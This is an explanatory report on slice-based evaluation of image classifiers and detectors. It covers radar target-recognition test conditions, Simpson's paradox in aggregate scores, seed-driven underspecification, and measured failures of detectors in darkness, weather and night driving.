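# Slice-based evaluation of image models: measuring performance separately for each recorded condition

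## What is a slice, and what do an image's condition tags record?

Slice-based evaluation tests image models, which are trained systems that report what an image contains. The tester records the circumstances of each test image, such as the time of day or the kind of ground, then groups the images by those records into slices and scores the model on each slice separately to find failures that an average over all the images would hide. Radar engineers were already doing this in the 1990s under other names. The word "slice" came later, with the tools that software companies use to check their machine-learning models.

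### What the models return, and how testers score them

Image models come in two main kinds. A classifier takes a whole image and returns a label, such as "duck". A detector returns boxes around the objects it finds, with a label for each box. Both usually produce a number first, which counts as a positive answer if it is above a value called the threshold. Radar engineers use these terms a little differently. In *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, Dudgeon (1998) used "detection" to mean deciding whether any target is present, and "classification" to mean deciding which target it is.

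A test set is a collection of images that the developers kept out of training and whose correct answers the tester knows. Suppose a camera over a pond reports whether a live duck is in view. The test set has 50 of the camera's images, 20 with a live duck and 30 without. The camera correctly reports a duck in 16 of the 20 and wrongly reports one in 3 of the 30.

- Accuracy is the share of all images on which the model is right: 16 + 27 = 43 of 50, or 86%.
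- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of real targets that the model reports: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of images without a target on which the model reports one: 3 of 30, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of the model's reports that are right: 16 of 19, or 84%.

Prevalence, the share of images that contain the target, is 40% here. It strongly affects precision, because when the target is rare, there are few correct reports relative to false alarms.

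Testers usually score detectors by average precision. The tester first decides which of the model's boxes are correct, commonly by requiring that the overlap between the model's box and the true box be at least half of the area the two cover together. The tester then ranks all the boxes by the model's confidence and works down the list, computing precision and recall at each step. Average precision is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve. If there are two real ducks and three boxes, and the boxes in falling order of confidence are right, wrong and right, then precision is 1/1 at the first correct box and 2/3 at the second, and the average precision is 0.83.

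These scores can make the same model look very different. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues tested how well a widely used classifier told cars from everything else in 50,000 photographs. The area under its curve of recall against false-alarm rate was 99.77%, so it almost always scored a random car image higher than a random image of something else. Yet no threshold gave it both precision and recall above 85%.

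Fields also define the probability of a false alarm differently, which matters when images contain objects that resemble the target. Higdon (2001), in *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation*, divided the number of false alarms by the number of objects that could pass for the target. The list above divides by the number of images without a target, most of which may contain nothing that could be mistaken for one. For models that choose among several labels, Higdon presented the results in a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true identity. In his made-up example, the model identifies system A correctly 90% of the time, mistakes it for system B 5% of the time and calls it something else the remaining 5%.

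### Conditions, tags and slices

Another invented image from the pond shows a marsh at dusk, with a wooden decoy on the water and no live duck. A tester might record the following about it.

| Item | Value | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Live duck in view | no | class label, the answer sought |
| Time of day | dusk | condition |
| Terrain | marsh | condition |
| Decoy in view | yes | condition |
| Material of the decoy | painted wood | attribute of an object shown |

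A condition is a circumstance of the image other than the answer the model is asked to give. A condition tag is the recorded value of one condition for one image, such as "dusk" or "marsh", and all the tags together are the condition metadata. A slice is the set of all test images that share a given tag or combination of tags. An image tagged "dusk", "marsh" and "decoy present" belongs to the slice for each of those tags and to several combined slices, such as dusk with a decoy present.

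The number of slices grows quickly when tags are combined. Three times of day, four terrains and a yes-or-no tag for decoys give 59 slices: nine that use one tag, 26 that use two and 24 that use all three. In general, three conditions with *a*, *b* and *c* possible values give (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1)(*c* + 1) − 1 slices. Each condition can take any of its values or be left unspecified, and the 1 is subtracted because leaving all three unspecified gives the whole test set.

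A slice's accuracy is the fraction of its images that the model gets right. The slice gap is the difference in a score between one slice and another, or between a slice and the rest of the test set. Worst-slice accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the slices the tester examined. Choosing a suitable score for each slice is difficult when decoys are present.

The table separates three things that are easy to confuse. Dusk is a condition of capture, because it would be the same whatever was on the water. The decoy's material is an attribute of something in the picture, as a person's eyeglasses would be in a portrait. The label is what the model has to get right. A tester can slice by any of them, but slicing by the label changes the meaning of the score: accuracy is recall among images with a live duck, and 100% minus the false-alarm rate among images without one.

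A slice can combine an attribute with the label, as in an experiment by Eyuboglu and colleagues. From CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs annotated for 40 attributes, they selected images so that eyeglasses and neckties tended to occur together, with a correlation of 0.8. They then trained a classifier to detect neckties. Among people without a necktie, they reported that the model was right 99.1% of the time overall but only 51.9% of the time for those wearing eyeglasses. (The code beside the 51.9% figure appears to count false alarms instead of correct answers, which would make the accuracy 48.1%. Either way, the model did about as well as chance.) The experiment shows that necktie tags alone can't identify this slice, people with eyeglasses but no necktie. It doesn't show how often such failures arise on their own, because the researchers engineered this one.

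Tags come from four sources. A camera or its operator can record the time, place and settings when the image is taken. An experimenter can set up the conditions, in the field or in a simulator, and so know them in advance. People can annotate images afterward. Finally, a second model or a simpler program can assign tags.

### From radar conditions to software slices

Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture of the ground, by day or night, from radio echoes that a moving antenna collects. In *Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, El-Darymli, Gill and colleagues (2016) traced the term "automatic target recognition", which means recognizing objects in such sensor data by computer, to military work of the early 1980s. Recognition is difficult because a vehicle's radar image varies. Dudgeon listed the reasons: the vehicle turns, the turret rotates, somebody opens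 a hatch or straps on a fuel drum, or a net or tree covers part of it. Other man-made objects nearby may also resemble the vehicle. Radar engineers call these objects confusers, and this report counts them as decoys whether or not anyone meant them to deceive.

The American MSTAR programme (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) turned such a list into a plan for testing. In *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) described the conditions the programme had chosen to reflect real battlefields. Targets would face every compass direction, and the radar would view them from a range of depression angles (angles below the horizontal). The extended conditions also included the position of movable parts, optional equipment, partial concealment and differences between individual vehicles of one type. They justified the list by arguing that a recogniser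 that matches new images against stored measurements can handle only the scenarios in its store, whereas one that predicts how a target would look under a supposed condition does not need earlier measurements from that condition.

Standard conditions, unlike extended ones, stay close to the training data. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) gives the usual distinction. Under standard conditions, the test vehicles have the same serial numbers and configurations as the training vehicles, and the viewing angle changes only modestly. Extended conditions involve substantial changes in depression angle, movable parts or vehicle version. In 1998, evaluators of MSTAR recognition reported near-perfect results close to the training conditions, then isolated the effects of single conditions and of combinations. That order makes sense because when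 a model starts near 100%, it is easy to see how much each added condition lowers its score. *MSTAR evaluation methodology* (Ross and Mossing, 1999) reviewed three years of the programme's independent evaluations and treated the selection of test conditions as part of the method, alongside the choice of scores.

The public MSTAR data are an early example of images that carry their own condition metadata. Each file begins with a header that holds details of the ground, the sensor and the image, as Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross explained in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*. The data comprise 17,096 target images of 11 target types, at depression angles of 15, 17, 30 and 45 degrees. Wise and colleagues divided the operating conditions into target, sensing and environment groups. In radar, the term "operating conditions" therefore covers attributes of the object, such as which version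 of a tank it is, as well as circumstances of capture, such as the angle of view.

Wise and colleagues assembled ten test "missions" of 120 images each from this stock, which are combined slices under another name. The baseline mission has 40% targets (variants of the T-72 tank), 10% confusers (lookalikes) and 50% clutter, meaning background that a first-pass filter had flagged as target-like. One mission changes only the clutter, replacing features such as fences, tree lines and parking lots with small buildings and other vehicles. Two others change only the mix, with targets at 60% and 30%. The confuser mission adds a truck and a bulldozer to the lookalikes and triples the share of confusers at the expense of clutter, so a drop in performance there has more than one possible cause.

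That bulldozer also shows that the same image can be labeled differently for different tasks. Wise and colleagues counted it as a confuser. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) describes the standard ten-class test, in which the same bulldozer is one of the ten things the model must name.

According to Higdon, radar data collections seldom tested complex combinations of conditions, because a common method was to change one condition at a time from a baseline. For example, collectors might start with a T-72 on grass with its turret forward, rotate the turret by 30 degrees, take the images, and turn the turret back before changing anything else. With three two-valued factors, this method covers four of the eight possible situations and omits those where two or three difficulties occur together. Higdon recommended factorial designs,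 which test every combination, or carefully chosen fractions of them when the full set costs too much.

The MSTAR conditions have been in use for many years, and their definitions have changed over time. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) still trains at 17 degrees and tests at 15 for the standard condition, then uses 30 and 45 degrees for an extended one. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 17 versions of the standard trial and more than 33 of the extended trial in the literature, which prevents direct comparison of many published results. Two papers that both report accuracy under "extended operating conditions" may have tested different things, so readers need each slice's definition as well as its name.

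A list of conditions also does not carry over from one sensor to another. Kahler, Blasch and Goodwon (2007), in *Operating condition modeling for ATR fusion assessment*, pointed out that the conditions affecting the data can vary significantly between ordinary cameras, infrared sensors and radar. Darkness, for example, is a serious problem for the pond camera but hardly affects a radar that supplies its own illumination.

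Audits of face analysis applied the same procedure to attributes of people. *Gender Shades* (Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female, and grouped the faces by skin type and sex. The highest error rate among the systems was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women are a combined slice, defined by both skin type and sex. A table with one row for women and another for darker skin would have shown lower error rates, because each row would also have included faces that the systems classified more accurately.

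The word "slice" had entered machine learning by then. An early source is *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013), which describes Google's system for predicting which advertisements people will click. A 2016 commentary of the same name quotes the paper's warning that a small gain in an aggregate score may be a mixture of gains and losses in different countries or on different search topics. McMahan, Holt and colleagues therefore reported performance on "various slicings of the data" as well as in total. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) then treated slicing as a research problem in itself. It introduced Slice Finder, a tool that searches for large, interpretable subsets of the data on which the model does badly. The subsets must be interpretable because people can act on them more easily than on arbitrary clusters. *AutoSlicer*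 (2022) does the same search at a larger scale, partly to stop companies from releasing new models that do poorly on a sensitive slice.

Images are harder to slice than click records, which already include a country and a search topic. Photographs of vintage cars can be evaluated as a slice only if a person or a program has tagged the cars. Eyuboglu and colleagues call a slice "hidden" when the metadata contain no annotation for it, and *AttributionScanner* (2024) says the expense of metadata limits most existing methods.

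## How can a good average hide a failing condition?

In aggregate accuracy, meaning accuracy over the whole test set, each condition counts in proportion to its number of images. A model can do very badly under a rare condition and lose little overall. Suppose the tester divides the test set into slices that don't overlap and that together contain every image. Then

aggregate accuracy = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*a*ₖ

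where *w* is a slice's share of the images and *a* is the model's accuracy on that slice. Each term equals the number of correct answers in one slice divided by the number of images in the whole test set, so the sum counts every correct answer once. The formula fails for overlapping slices. A tester can't add up scores for "night" and "decoy present", for instance, because an image with both tags would count twice.

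The invented pond camera now has a test set of 10,000 images, with these invented results.

| Slice | Images | Share | Accuracy | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, no decoy | 8,000 | 80% | 98% | 7,840 | 160 |
| Day, decoy | 1,000 | 10% | 90% | 900 | 100 |
| Night, no decoy | 900 | 9% | 90% | 810 | 90 |
| Night, decoy | 100 | 1% | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| All images | 10,000 | 100% | 95.9% | 9,590 | 410 |

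The camera is right 95.9% of the time overall, but only 40% of the time at night with a decoy in view. That slice has so little weight in the average that getting all of its images wrong would lower overall accuracy only to 95.5%, and getting them all right would raise it only to 96.5%.

Slicing by one tag at a time only partly reveals the failure. The camera gets 850 of the 1,000 night images right (85%) and 940 of the 1,100 decoy images right (85.5%). A tester would notice that both slices are below average, but neither is near the 40% accuracy on night images with a decoy, because nine-tenths of the night images have no decoy and ten-elevenths of the decoy images come from daytime.

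These figures put no limit on the number of errors in the combined slice. If the camera makes *x* errors at night with a decoy, it must make 150 − *x* at night without a decoy to match the night total, 160 − *x* by day with a decoy to match the decoy total, and 100 + *x* on everything else to match the aggregate. All of these counts are possible for any *x* from 0 to 100, so a tester who knows the aggregate and both single-tag scores still has to compute the combined slice to learn whether the camera gets all of it right or none of it.

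### How low a slice can go

Readers of published results often have only the aggregate and a rough idea of how common a condition is. That is enough to work out the worst case. Let *A* be the aggregate accuracy and *w* the slice's share of the images. The slice does worst when the model is right on every image outside it, so that all the errors, a share 1 − *A* of the test set, fall inside. They then make up (1 − *A*)/*w* of the slice, and the lowest possible accuracy is

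1 − (1 − *A*)/*w*, or zero if that is negative.

The model's aggregate accuracy is 95.9%, so it is wrong on 4.1% of the images. If all of those errors were in a slice with 10% of the images, accuracy on that slice would be 59%. Accuracy on a slice with 1% of the images could be 0%, and the remaining errors would be in other slices. In general, a model can be wrong on every image in a slice if the slice's share of the images is no larger than the model's overall error rate.

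Aggregate accuracy guarantees little about rare conditions unless it is very close to 100%. If a slice has 1% of the images, the aggregate must be at least 99.5% to guarantee even 50% accuracy on that slice, and at least 99.9% to guarantee 90%.

The bound is the lowest accuracy on a slice that the aggregate allows, not an estimate of the model's accuracy there. In the invented example, daytime images with a decoy make up 10% of the test set, so the bound allows accuracy as low as 59% on them, but the camera's actual accuracy is 90%. Most models make errors across slices, as this one does, with 160 of its 410 errors in the easiest slice.

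### The same model with a different mix

The aggregate also depends on which images the tester collected. Their proportions may differ from the deployment mix, which is the proportions in which conditions occur where the model will be used. Suppose someone installs the invented camera at a pond where the four situations in the table are equally common. The expected accuracy there is (98 + 90 + 90 + 40)/4 = 79.5%, more than 16 points below the test result, although the model is the same. With other mixes, the figure could be anywhere from 40% to 98%. It therefore makes little sense to call 95.9% the camera's accuracy without stating the mix of images.

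Testers who know the deployment mix can do this reweighting themselves by multiplying each slice's accuracy by its share in deployment and adding the results. This needs no new images, but it assumes that the slices cover every situation the camera will be used in, since a condition absent from the test set has no accuracy to reweight. It also assumes that accuracy within each slice stays the same. If all the night images in the test set have a full moon, the 90% for night without a decoy may not hold on moonless nights. Reweighting can also give small slices more weight. In the equal mix, a quarter of the result depends on 100 images, and if the true accuracy there were 50% instead of 40%, the reweighted accuracy would be 82%.

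A plain average of slice scores also assumes a particular mix of conditions. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) warns that percentages from groups of different sizes don't give a meaningful average without weights. Simply averaging the four accuracies in the table gives 79.5%, but this assumes that a decoy at night is as common as an empty pond at noon. Equal weighting may be sensible if the tester cares about every condition equally, but the result doesn't predict how often the camera will be right.

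### Simpson's reversal

Averages can even rank two models in the wrong order if the models are tested on different mixes of conditions. In another invented comparison, model A is right on 96% of day images and 70% of night images, while model B is right on 98% and 80%. Model A's testers use 90% day images and get 0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 70 = 93.4%. Model B's testers use half day and half night images and get 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 80 = 89%. A buyer who sees only these averages will choose model A, although it is worse in both conditions.

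On model A's mix, model B would have scored 96.2%, 2.8 points higher than model A. The harder mix lowered its score by 7.2 points, so it scored 4.4 points lower than model A instead.

This is Simpson's reversal, or Simpson's paradox, named after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) describes it for medical treatments, where a new treatment cures a larger share of patients than the old one in every group but a smaller share overall. This can happen because each overall rate is a weighted average of the group rates, and the weights can differ between the two treatments. A well-known real case is admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in the autumn of 1973. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) reports that the overall acceptance rate was 44% for men and 35% for women, but women had the higher rate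 in most of the departments it plots. The reversal occurred because men and women applied to the departments in different proportions.

A reversal between two image models can occur only if their mixes of conditions differ and their ranges of slice accuracy overlap. A model's aggregate accuracy always lies between its lowest and highest slice accuracy, so if model B's lowest had been above model A's highest, model A could not have come out ahead under any mixes. Here the ranges overlap widely, since model B's night accuracy of 80% is well below model A's day accuracy of 96%.

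The reversal can't happen when both models are tested on the same images, because each slice then makes up the same share of the test set for both. Model B's overall lead is the average of its leads in the slices, weighted by those shares, so if it leads in every slice, it also leads overall. Comparisons between papers that used different test sets, such as the many versions of the MSTAR trials, lack this guarantee, so there is good reason to distrust them and to rerun both models on one set where possible.

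The argument works for accuracy, recall and the false-alarm rate, because the test images alone determine the weights, but it doesn't work for precision. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, showed that accuracy is a plain average over samples, whereas precision is a ratio of two sums whose denominator is the number of positive predictions the model made. They were writing about language models, but the algebra is the same for images.

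Suppose two cameras watch the same pond. The first reports 90 ducks by day, 81 of them correctly, and 10 at night, 5 of them correctly. Its precision is 90% by day, 50% at night and 86% overall. The second reports 50 ducks by day, 47 of them correctly, and 50 at night, 30 of them correctly. Its precision is higher both by day (94%) and at night (60%), but lower overall (77%), because half its reports come at night, when both cameras are less precise.

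Even when models are tested on the same images, the aggregate result can differ from the result in some slices. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) separates two sources of Simpson's paradox. In one, the groups all show the same result, but an uneven mix reverses it in the total, as with models A and B. In the other, the groups show different results, and the total matches only some of them. Suppose invented model C scores 99% by day and 62% at night, and model D scores 97% and 76%. On a shared test set with 10% night images, model C scores higher overall, 95.3% to 94.9%, although it is 14 points worse at night. Model D overtakes it once more than 12.5% of the images come from night. Both aggregates are correct, but the choice between the models depends on how often the camera will be used at night and how much the night errors matter.

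Two test sets adjusted to have the same mix of one condition may still differ in another, which makes it harder to tell what caused a gap between their scores.

### Equal averages, different slices

Models with the same average on the same images can also fail under different conditions. One reason is that several ways of solving a task may work equally well on ordinary images. A model may rely on a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the data but does not determine it. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists textures and backgrounds among the cues that models are known to exploit. For a pond camera, a duck-shaped outline on the water is a reliable sign of a duck as long as decoys are rare. On a test set with few decoys, a model that uses only the outline could get the same score as one that also uses the feathers.

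D'Amour and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its name in machine learning in their paper *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. To look for this, they repeated the same training and changed only the random seed, a number that sets the model's starting state and the order of its training data.

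D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe the main image experiment, in which the team trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. The copies performed practically equally on the standard test images. The team then tested them on ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as pixelation and motion blur to the same images. On some corruptions, the copies' scores varied "orders of magnitude more" than on the clean images, and a copy's result on one corruption could be a poor guide to its result on another. A larger model first trained on 300 million images showed a similar pattern.

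Two medical experiments from the same project come closer to slicing by condition. One tested models that look for eye disease in photographs of the retina, using images from a camera type absent from training. The other tested models that recognise skin conditions, and grouped the patients by estimated skin type. In both, changing the seed affected performance in these groups more than the ordinary test results suggested.

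Scores can be expected to vary somewhat more on a small slice, because there are fewer images over which accidental differences between models can cancel out. But sample size can't explain why scores spread out more on ImageNet-C, which applies each corruption to the standard test set, so the corrupted test is as large as the clean one.

The 2020 result still holds for at least one recent training method. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) proposes a method for making classifiers more robust to corruption, and includes a table of eight ResNet-18 training runs that differ only in seed. ResNet-18 is a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Accuracy ranges from 68.2% to 68.5% on ImageNet, and from 34.2% to 37.6% on ImageNet-C. Seeds 1 and 8 are the two extremes on ImageNet-C, but both score 68.5% on the clean ImageNet images.

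The paper presents this table as evidence of "minimal variance", which seems too generous. All eight runs beat the baseline of 32.9% on corrupted images, so the method's advantage doesn't depend on a lucky seed. But the size of the advantage varies with the seed, from 1.3 points with one to 4.7 with another. Seed 8 is unusual, but even without it the corrupted scores span 1.6 points, about five times the span on clean images.

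A tester might respond by training many copies of the model from different random seeds and keeping the one that does best on the difficult slice. This could work, but the tester needs a second test set to confirm the choice. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared seeds by certified robustness, which counts the images for which a proof guarantees that small changes won't alter the model's answer. For models trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, seeds that did well on one test set also did well on another, with correlations of at least 96.6%. For another dataset, Mars Frost, the correlation was weak. A seed that does well on the images used to choose it may therefore not do well on others.

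Random seeds also complicate ordinary comparisons between models. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated comparisons in medical imaging with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point between seeds. With that much variation, a lead of about 1 point was unconvincing at any test-set size, because more test images can't remove the effect of chance on a single training run. They suspect the problem is worse within groups of patients, but didn't test this, and their estimates of seed variation come from datasets with only a few hundred cases.

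### Does a better average usually mean better slices?

Aggregate accuracy can mislead, but there is some evidence that it rarely does. For *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) had people compare each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with three typical images of its class and mark which of sixteen factors, such as pose, background and lighting, were different. Across 209 models with many designs and training methods, those with similar overall accuracy also had very similar accuracy on each factor. If that were true everywhere, slicing would show which conditions are hard but would seldom change which model to choose.

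The same study found that training choices can nevertheless move errors from one condition to another. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues measured this with an error ratio, the error rate on a factor divided by the model's overall error rate. A ratio of 1 means the factor is no harder than average. (The invented camera's ratio at night with a decoy is 60% divided by 4.1%, or nearly 15.) They trained ResNet-50 repeatedly, changing only the random seed and the strength of colour jitter, which randomly alters the brightness, contrast and colours of the training images. Stronger jitter lowered the error ratios for colour and brightness but raised the ratio for pose.

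The conclusion that colour jitter "hurts robustness to pose" is right if robustness means an even spread of errors, but the model may not have made more mistakes on images with unusual poses. Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of those images and 25% of all images, a ratio of 0.80. If jitter lowers the overall error rate to 24.4% and changes nothing for pose, the ratio rises to 0.82. Pose also remained one of the easier factors, with ratios around 0.8. The error rates themselves would show whether jitter reduces accuracy on pose.

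More recently, *Simple, Safe, and Overlooked* (2026) tested a related technique that changes the colour statistics of training images, and varied how often it was applied. When it altered every batch, balanced accuracy (the average of the recall for each class) was more than 0.02 below the dataset's best setting on eight of twelve medical image datasets. This supports the part of the finding that colour changes in training can reduce accuracy on familiar data. The scores are for whole datasets, so they don't show how accuracy varies with pose.

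The strongest evidence against relying on the average comes from *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Earlier studies had found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually have higher accuracy on data from new places, and many researchers took this as a sign that spurious cues rarely do much harm. Salaudeen and colleagues trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched the new data for subsets where the relationship between the two accuracies disappears or reverses.

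In one dataset of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, models trained on images from three locations and were tested on images from a fourth. Across the whole fourth location, the correlation between accuracy there and accuracy on the familiar locations was 0.89. On a subset of up to 1,000 images, about 16% of the total, it was −0.77, so models that were more accurate on the familiar locations tended to be less accurate on the subset. The subset included infrared images and partly hidden bobcats, but left out some daylight images with a bobcat in the centre of the frame. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 overall and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, or 77% of the data.

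To check that the negative correlations didn't appear just because they had searched for them, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets using one group of models and measured the correlations on others. They also repeated the chest X-ray test with entirely different model designs in the two groups, which changed the strength of the result but not the conclusion. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so the chosen subsets aren't just the hardest images.

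The size of the effect still varies a lot between datasets. In PACS, which tests whether models can recognise objects in sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation had only 250 images, or 6% of the data. Accordingly, the published abstract says that the positive correlation "can be" a product of aggregation, where an earlier version of the paper had "is often".

These results are compatible with those of *ImageNet-X*, in which Youbi Idrissi and colleagues looked at sixteen broad factors in images from the same source as the training data. Salaudeen and colleagues instead searched images from new sources, without using tags. Aggregate accuracy may be a fair guide to performance on broad slices of familiar data, but a much poorer one for particular groups of images from a new place. A tester about to install a camera at a new pond has more reason to worry about the second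 case.

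## In which conditions have image models been found to fail?

Testers have measured large failures in poor light and bad weather, in places absent from the training data, in images that lack a cue the model relies on, and on partly covered objects. Some testers alter a fixed set of images, for example by darkening them, so they know exactly what changed but not how well the darkened images match real ones taken at night. Others compare real images from different conditions, but those images usually differ in other ways too.

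### Poor light and bad weather

Rescue teams search for missing people by flying drones over large areas and running detectors on the footage. Published results for these detectors mostly come from calm, clear days, although rescuers often need them in storms, smoke or darkness. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) measured how the performance of three detectors changes when conditions get worse.

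Vinaykumar and Kamasani used two public collections of images. HERIDAL's 101 test images show 337 people in wilderness from high above. SARD's 862 test images, taken from lower down, show 1,097 people, played by actors pretending to be lost or injured. For each collection, they trained three detectors with quite different designs, Faster R-CNN, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR, on clear images. They then altered the test images with nine simulated effects, such as smoke, rain and low light, at three strengths each. They chose each detector's threshold on unaltered images and kept it fixed, because a rescue team can't retune its detector mid-flight to suit the conditions.

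Vinaykumar and Kamasani simulated low light by darkening the images, adding the bluish tint of twilight, and adding the noise that cameras produce when light is scarce. They used three strengths, darkening the images by 1.6, 2.9 and 4.5 stops, where each stop halves the light. The strongest leaves about 4.5% of the light, which they describe as dim dusk, not darkness. The table gives the share of people each detector found.

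| Images and detector | Unaltered | 1.6 stops darker | 2.9 stops darker | 4.5 stops darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERIDAL, Faster R-CNN | 74.5% | 45.1% | 11.0% | 0% |
| HERIDAL, RT-DETR | 79.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HERIDAL, YOLOv11 | 76.9% | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |
| SARD, Faster R-CNN | 87.9% | 41.9% | 7.7% | 0% |
| SARD, RT-DETR | 88.8% | 26.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| SARD, YOLOv11 | 89.1% | 18.4% | 0.7% | 0% |

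At the strongest setting, all three detectors found nobody in either collection. Lowering the threshold would not have fixed this, because average precision, which covers every threshold, was at most 1%. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained YOLOv11 on SARD twice more with different random seeds, and both new copies also found nobody, so bad luck in training does not explain that model's failure.

The darkened images still held some of the information needed to detect people, though how much is uncertain. People were clearly visible at the mildest setting, where Faster R-CNN found 45% of them in the same HERIDAL images in which RT-DETR found none. After Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained the SARD detectors further on images darkened to the two milder levels, the detectors found between 6% and 19% of people at the strongest level, which was absent from their training images. Lack of training on dark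 images therefore explains part of the failure, but the remaining people may be impossible to find with any detector that uses ordinary light.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani also tested the SARD-trained YOLOv11 on real night scenes. They took the 300 darkest images from part of VisDrone, another collection of drone images, and checked by eye that each showed dusk or night. The detector found 2 of the 759 people in them, which is close to the simulated result. However, the images show artificially lit city streets, and the people in them differ from SARD's actors in size and surroundings. Vinaykumar and Kamasani say they would need daytime images of the same streets to separate the effect of darkness from that of the change in setting. The extra training on darkened images raised the count only from 2 to 4, so either the simulation differs from real night in some important way, or the unfamiliar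 streets caused much of the problem.

Glare on water causes false alarms. Under the strongest simulated glare on SARD, Faster R-CNN's false alarms rose from 33 to 655, and its precision fell from 97% to 51%. False alarms are easier for an operator to notice than missed people, because when a detector misses everyone, the screen looks the same as it would over an empty hillside.

Two slices called "heavy rain" can present very different problems. Under the strongest simulated rain, the detectors still found 78% to 86% of people in SARD but at most 6% in HERIDAL. The likely reason is that Vinaykumar and Kamasani scaled the effects to the size of the image. HERIDAL's images are 4,000 pixels wide and SARD's are 640, but most people are about the same size in both, between 32 and 96 pixels by the usual convention for measuring boxes. The strongest motion blur, which caused a similar contrast between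 the datasets, smeared HERIDAL images across 100 pixels, more than a person's width, and SARD images across only 16.

How hazy an image looks is also a poor predictor of how well a model will perform. Simulated smoke and dust lowered contrast by almost the same amount, but at the strongest setting on SARD, YOLOv11 found 39% of people through the smoke and 6% through the dust. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not determine which feature of the dust caused the lower detection rate.

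Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime driving images from the BDD100K collection. They then tested them on images of real conditions from another collection, ACDC, with 490 taken in fog, 1,661 in rain, 496 in snow and 487 at night. The score was average precision, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people. Compared with clear test images from BDD100K, the score fell in relative terms by 0% to 3% in fog, 16% to 24% in snow, 19% to 35% in rain and 50% to 63% at night. YOLO11m, which scored best in clear weather, fell from 0.68 to 0.32 at night, a relative loss of 54%.

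The night results differ sharply by the kind of object.

| Object | Number in training images | Number in night test images | Relative fall at night, five detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 139,549 | 2,000 | 22–34% |
| Person | 16,784 | 829 | 35–49% |
| Truck | 7,424 | 22 | 73–91% |
| Bus | 2,732 | 57 | 77–88% |

The number of training examples fits the pattern better than the objects' size and structure do, since the detectors were trained on far more cars and people than trucks and buses. Mahin and colleagues suggest that detection of cars holds up well because cars are large and have a distinctive structure, but that can't be the whole explanation, because buses and trucks are larger and the detectors did much worse on them.

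The truck figures are also uncertain. The night images contained only 22 trucks, and each of the three YOLO detectors found five of them. Trucks were about 14 times rarer per image than in the clear test set, which would lower precision, and therefore average precision, even if the detectors recognised each truck just as well.

The reported loss also depends heavily on a small number of buses and trucks. The overall score gives the four kinds of object equal weight, so 79 buses and trucks count for as much as 2,829 cars and people. For YOLO11m, buses and trucks account for almost three-quarters of the loss at night. If the score covered only cars and people, the loss would still be serious, but it would be 27% instead of the reported 54%.

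Three of the five detectors had a higher average score in fog than in clear weather, which the published table records as a fall of zero, but all five did worse on people in fog, by 9% to 13%. Fog is unlikely to make objects easier to see. The foggy scenes come from a different collection and may have been easier in other respects, and the bus scores are based on only 23 buses.

The relative drop in score can also mislead anyone choosing a detector. Mahin and colleagues ranked Faster R-CNN the most robust of the five because it kept 80% of its clear-weather score on average, against 75% for YOLO11m. But YOLO11m started from a higher clear-weather score and still scored higher than Faster R-CNN in all four conditions, including night (0.32 against 0.28).

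Models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which take images or video together with a written question, have been tested this way more recently. In *NightSteps*, Takken and You (2026) showed two of them 115 short dashcam clips filmed at night in six cities and asked whether a marked pedestrian was about to cross the road. ChatGPT 5.5 was right on 79% of the clips and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 60%. Five people given the same task averaged 88%. Only 32 of the clips end in a crossing, so always answering "no" would have scored 72%, above Gemini and not far below ChatGPT.

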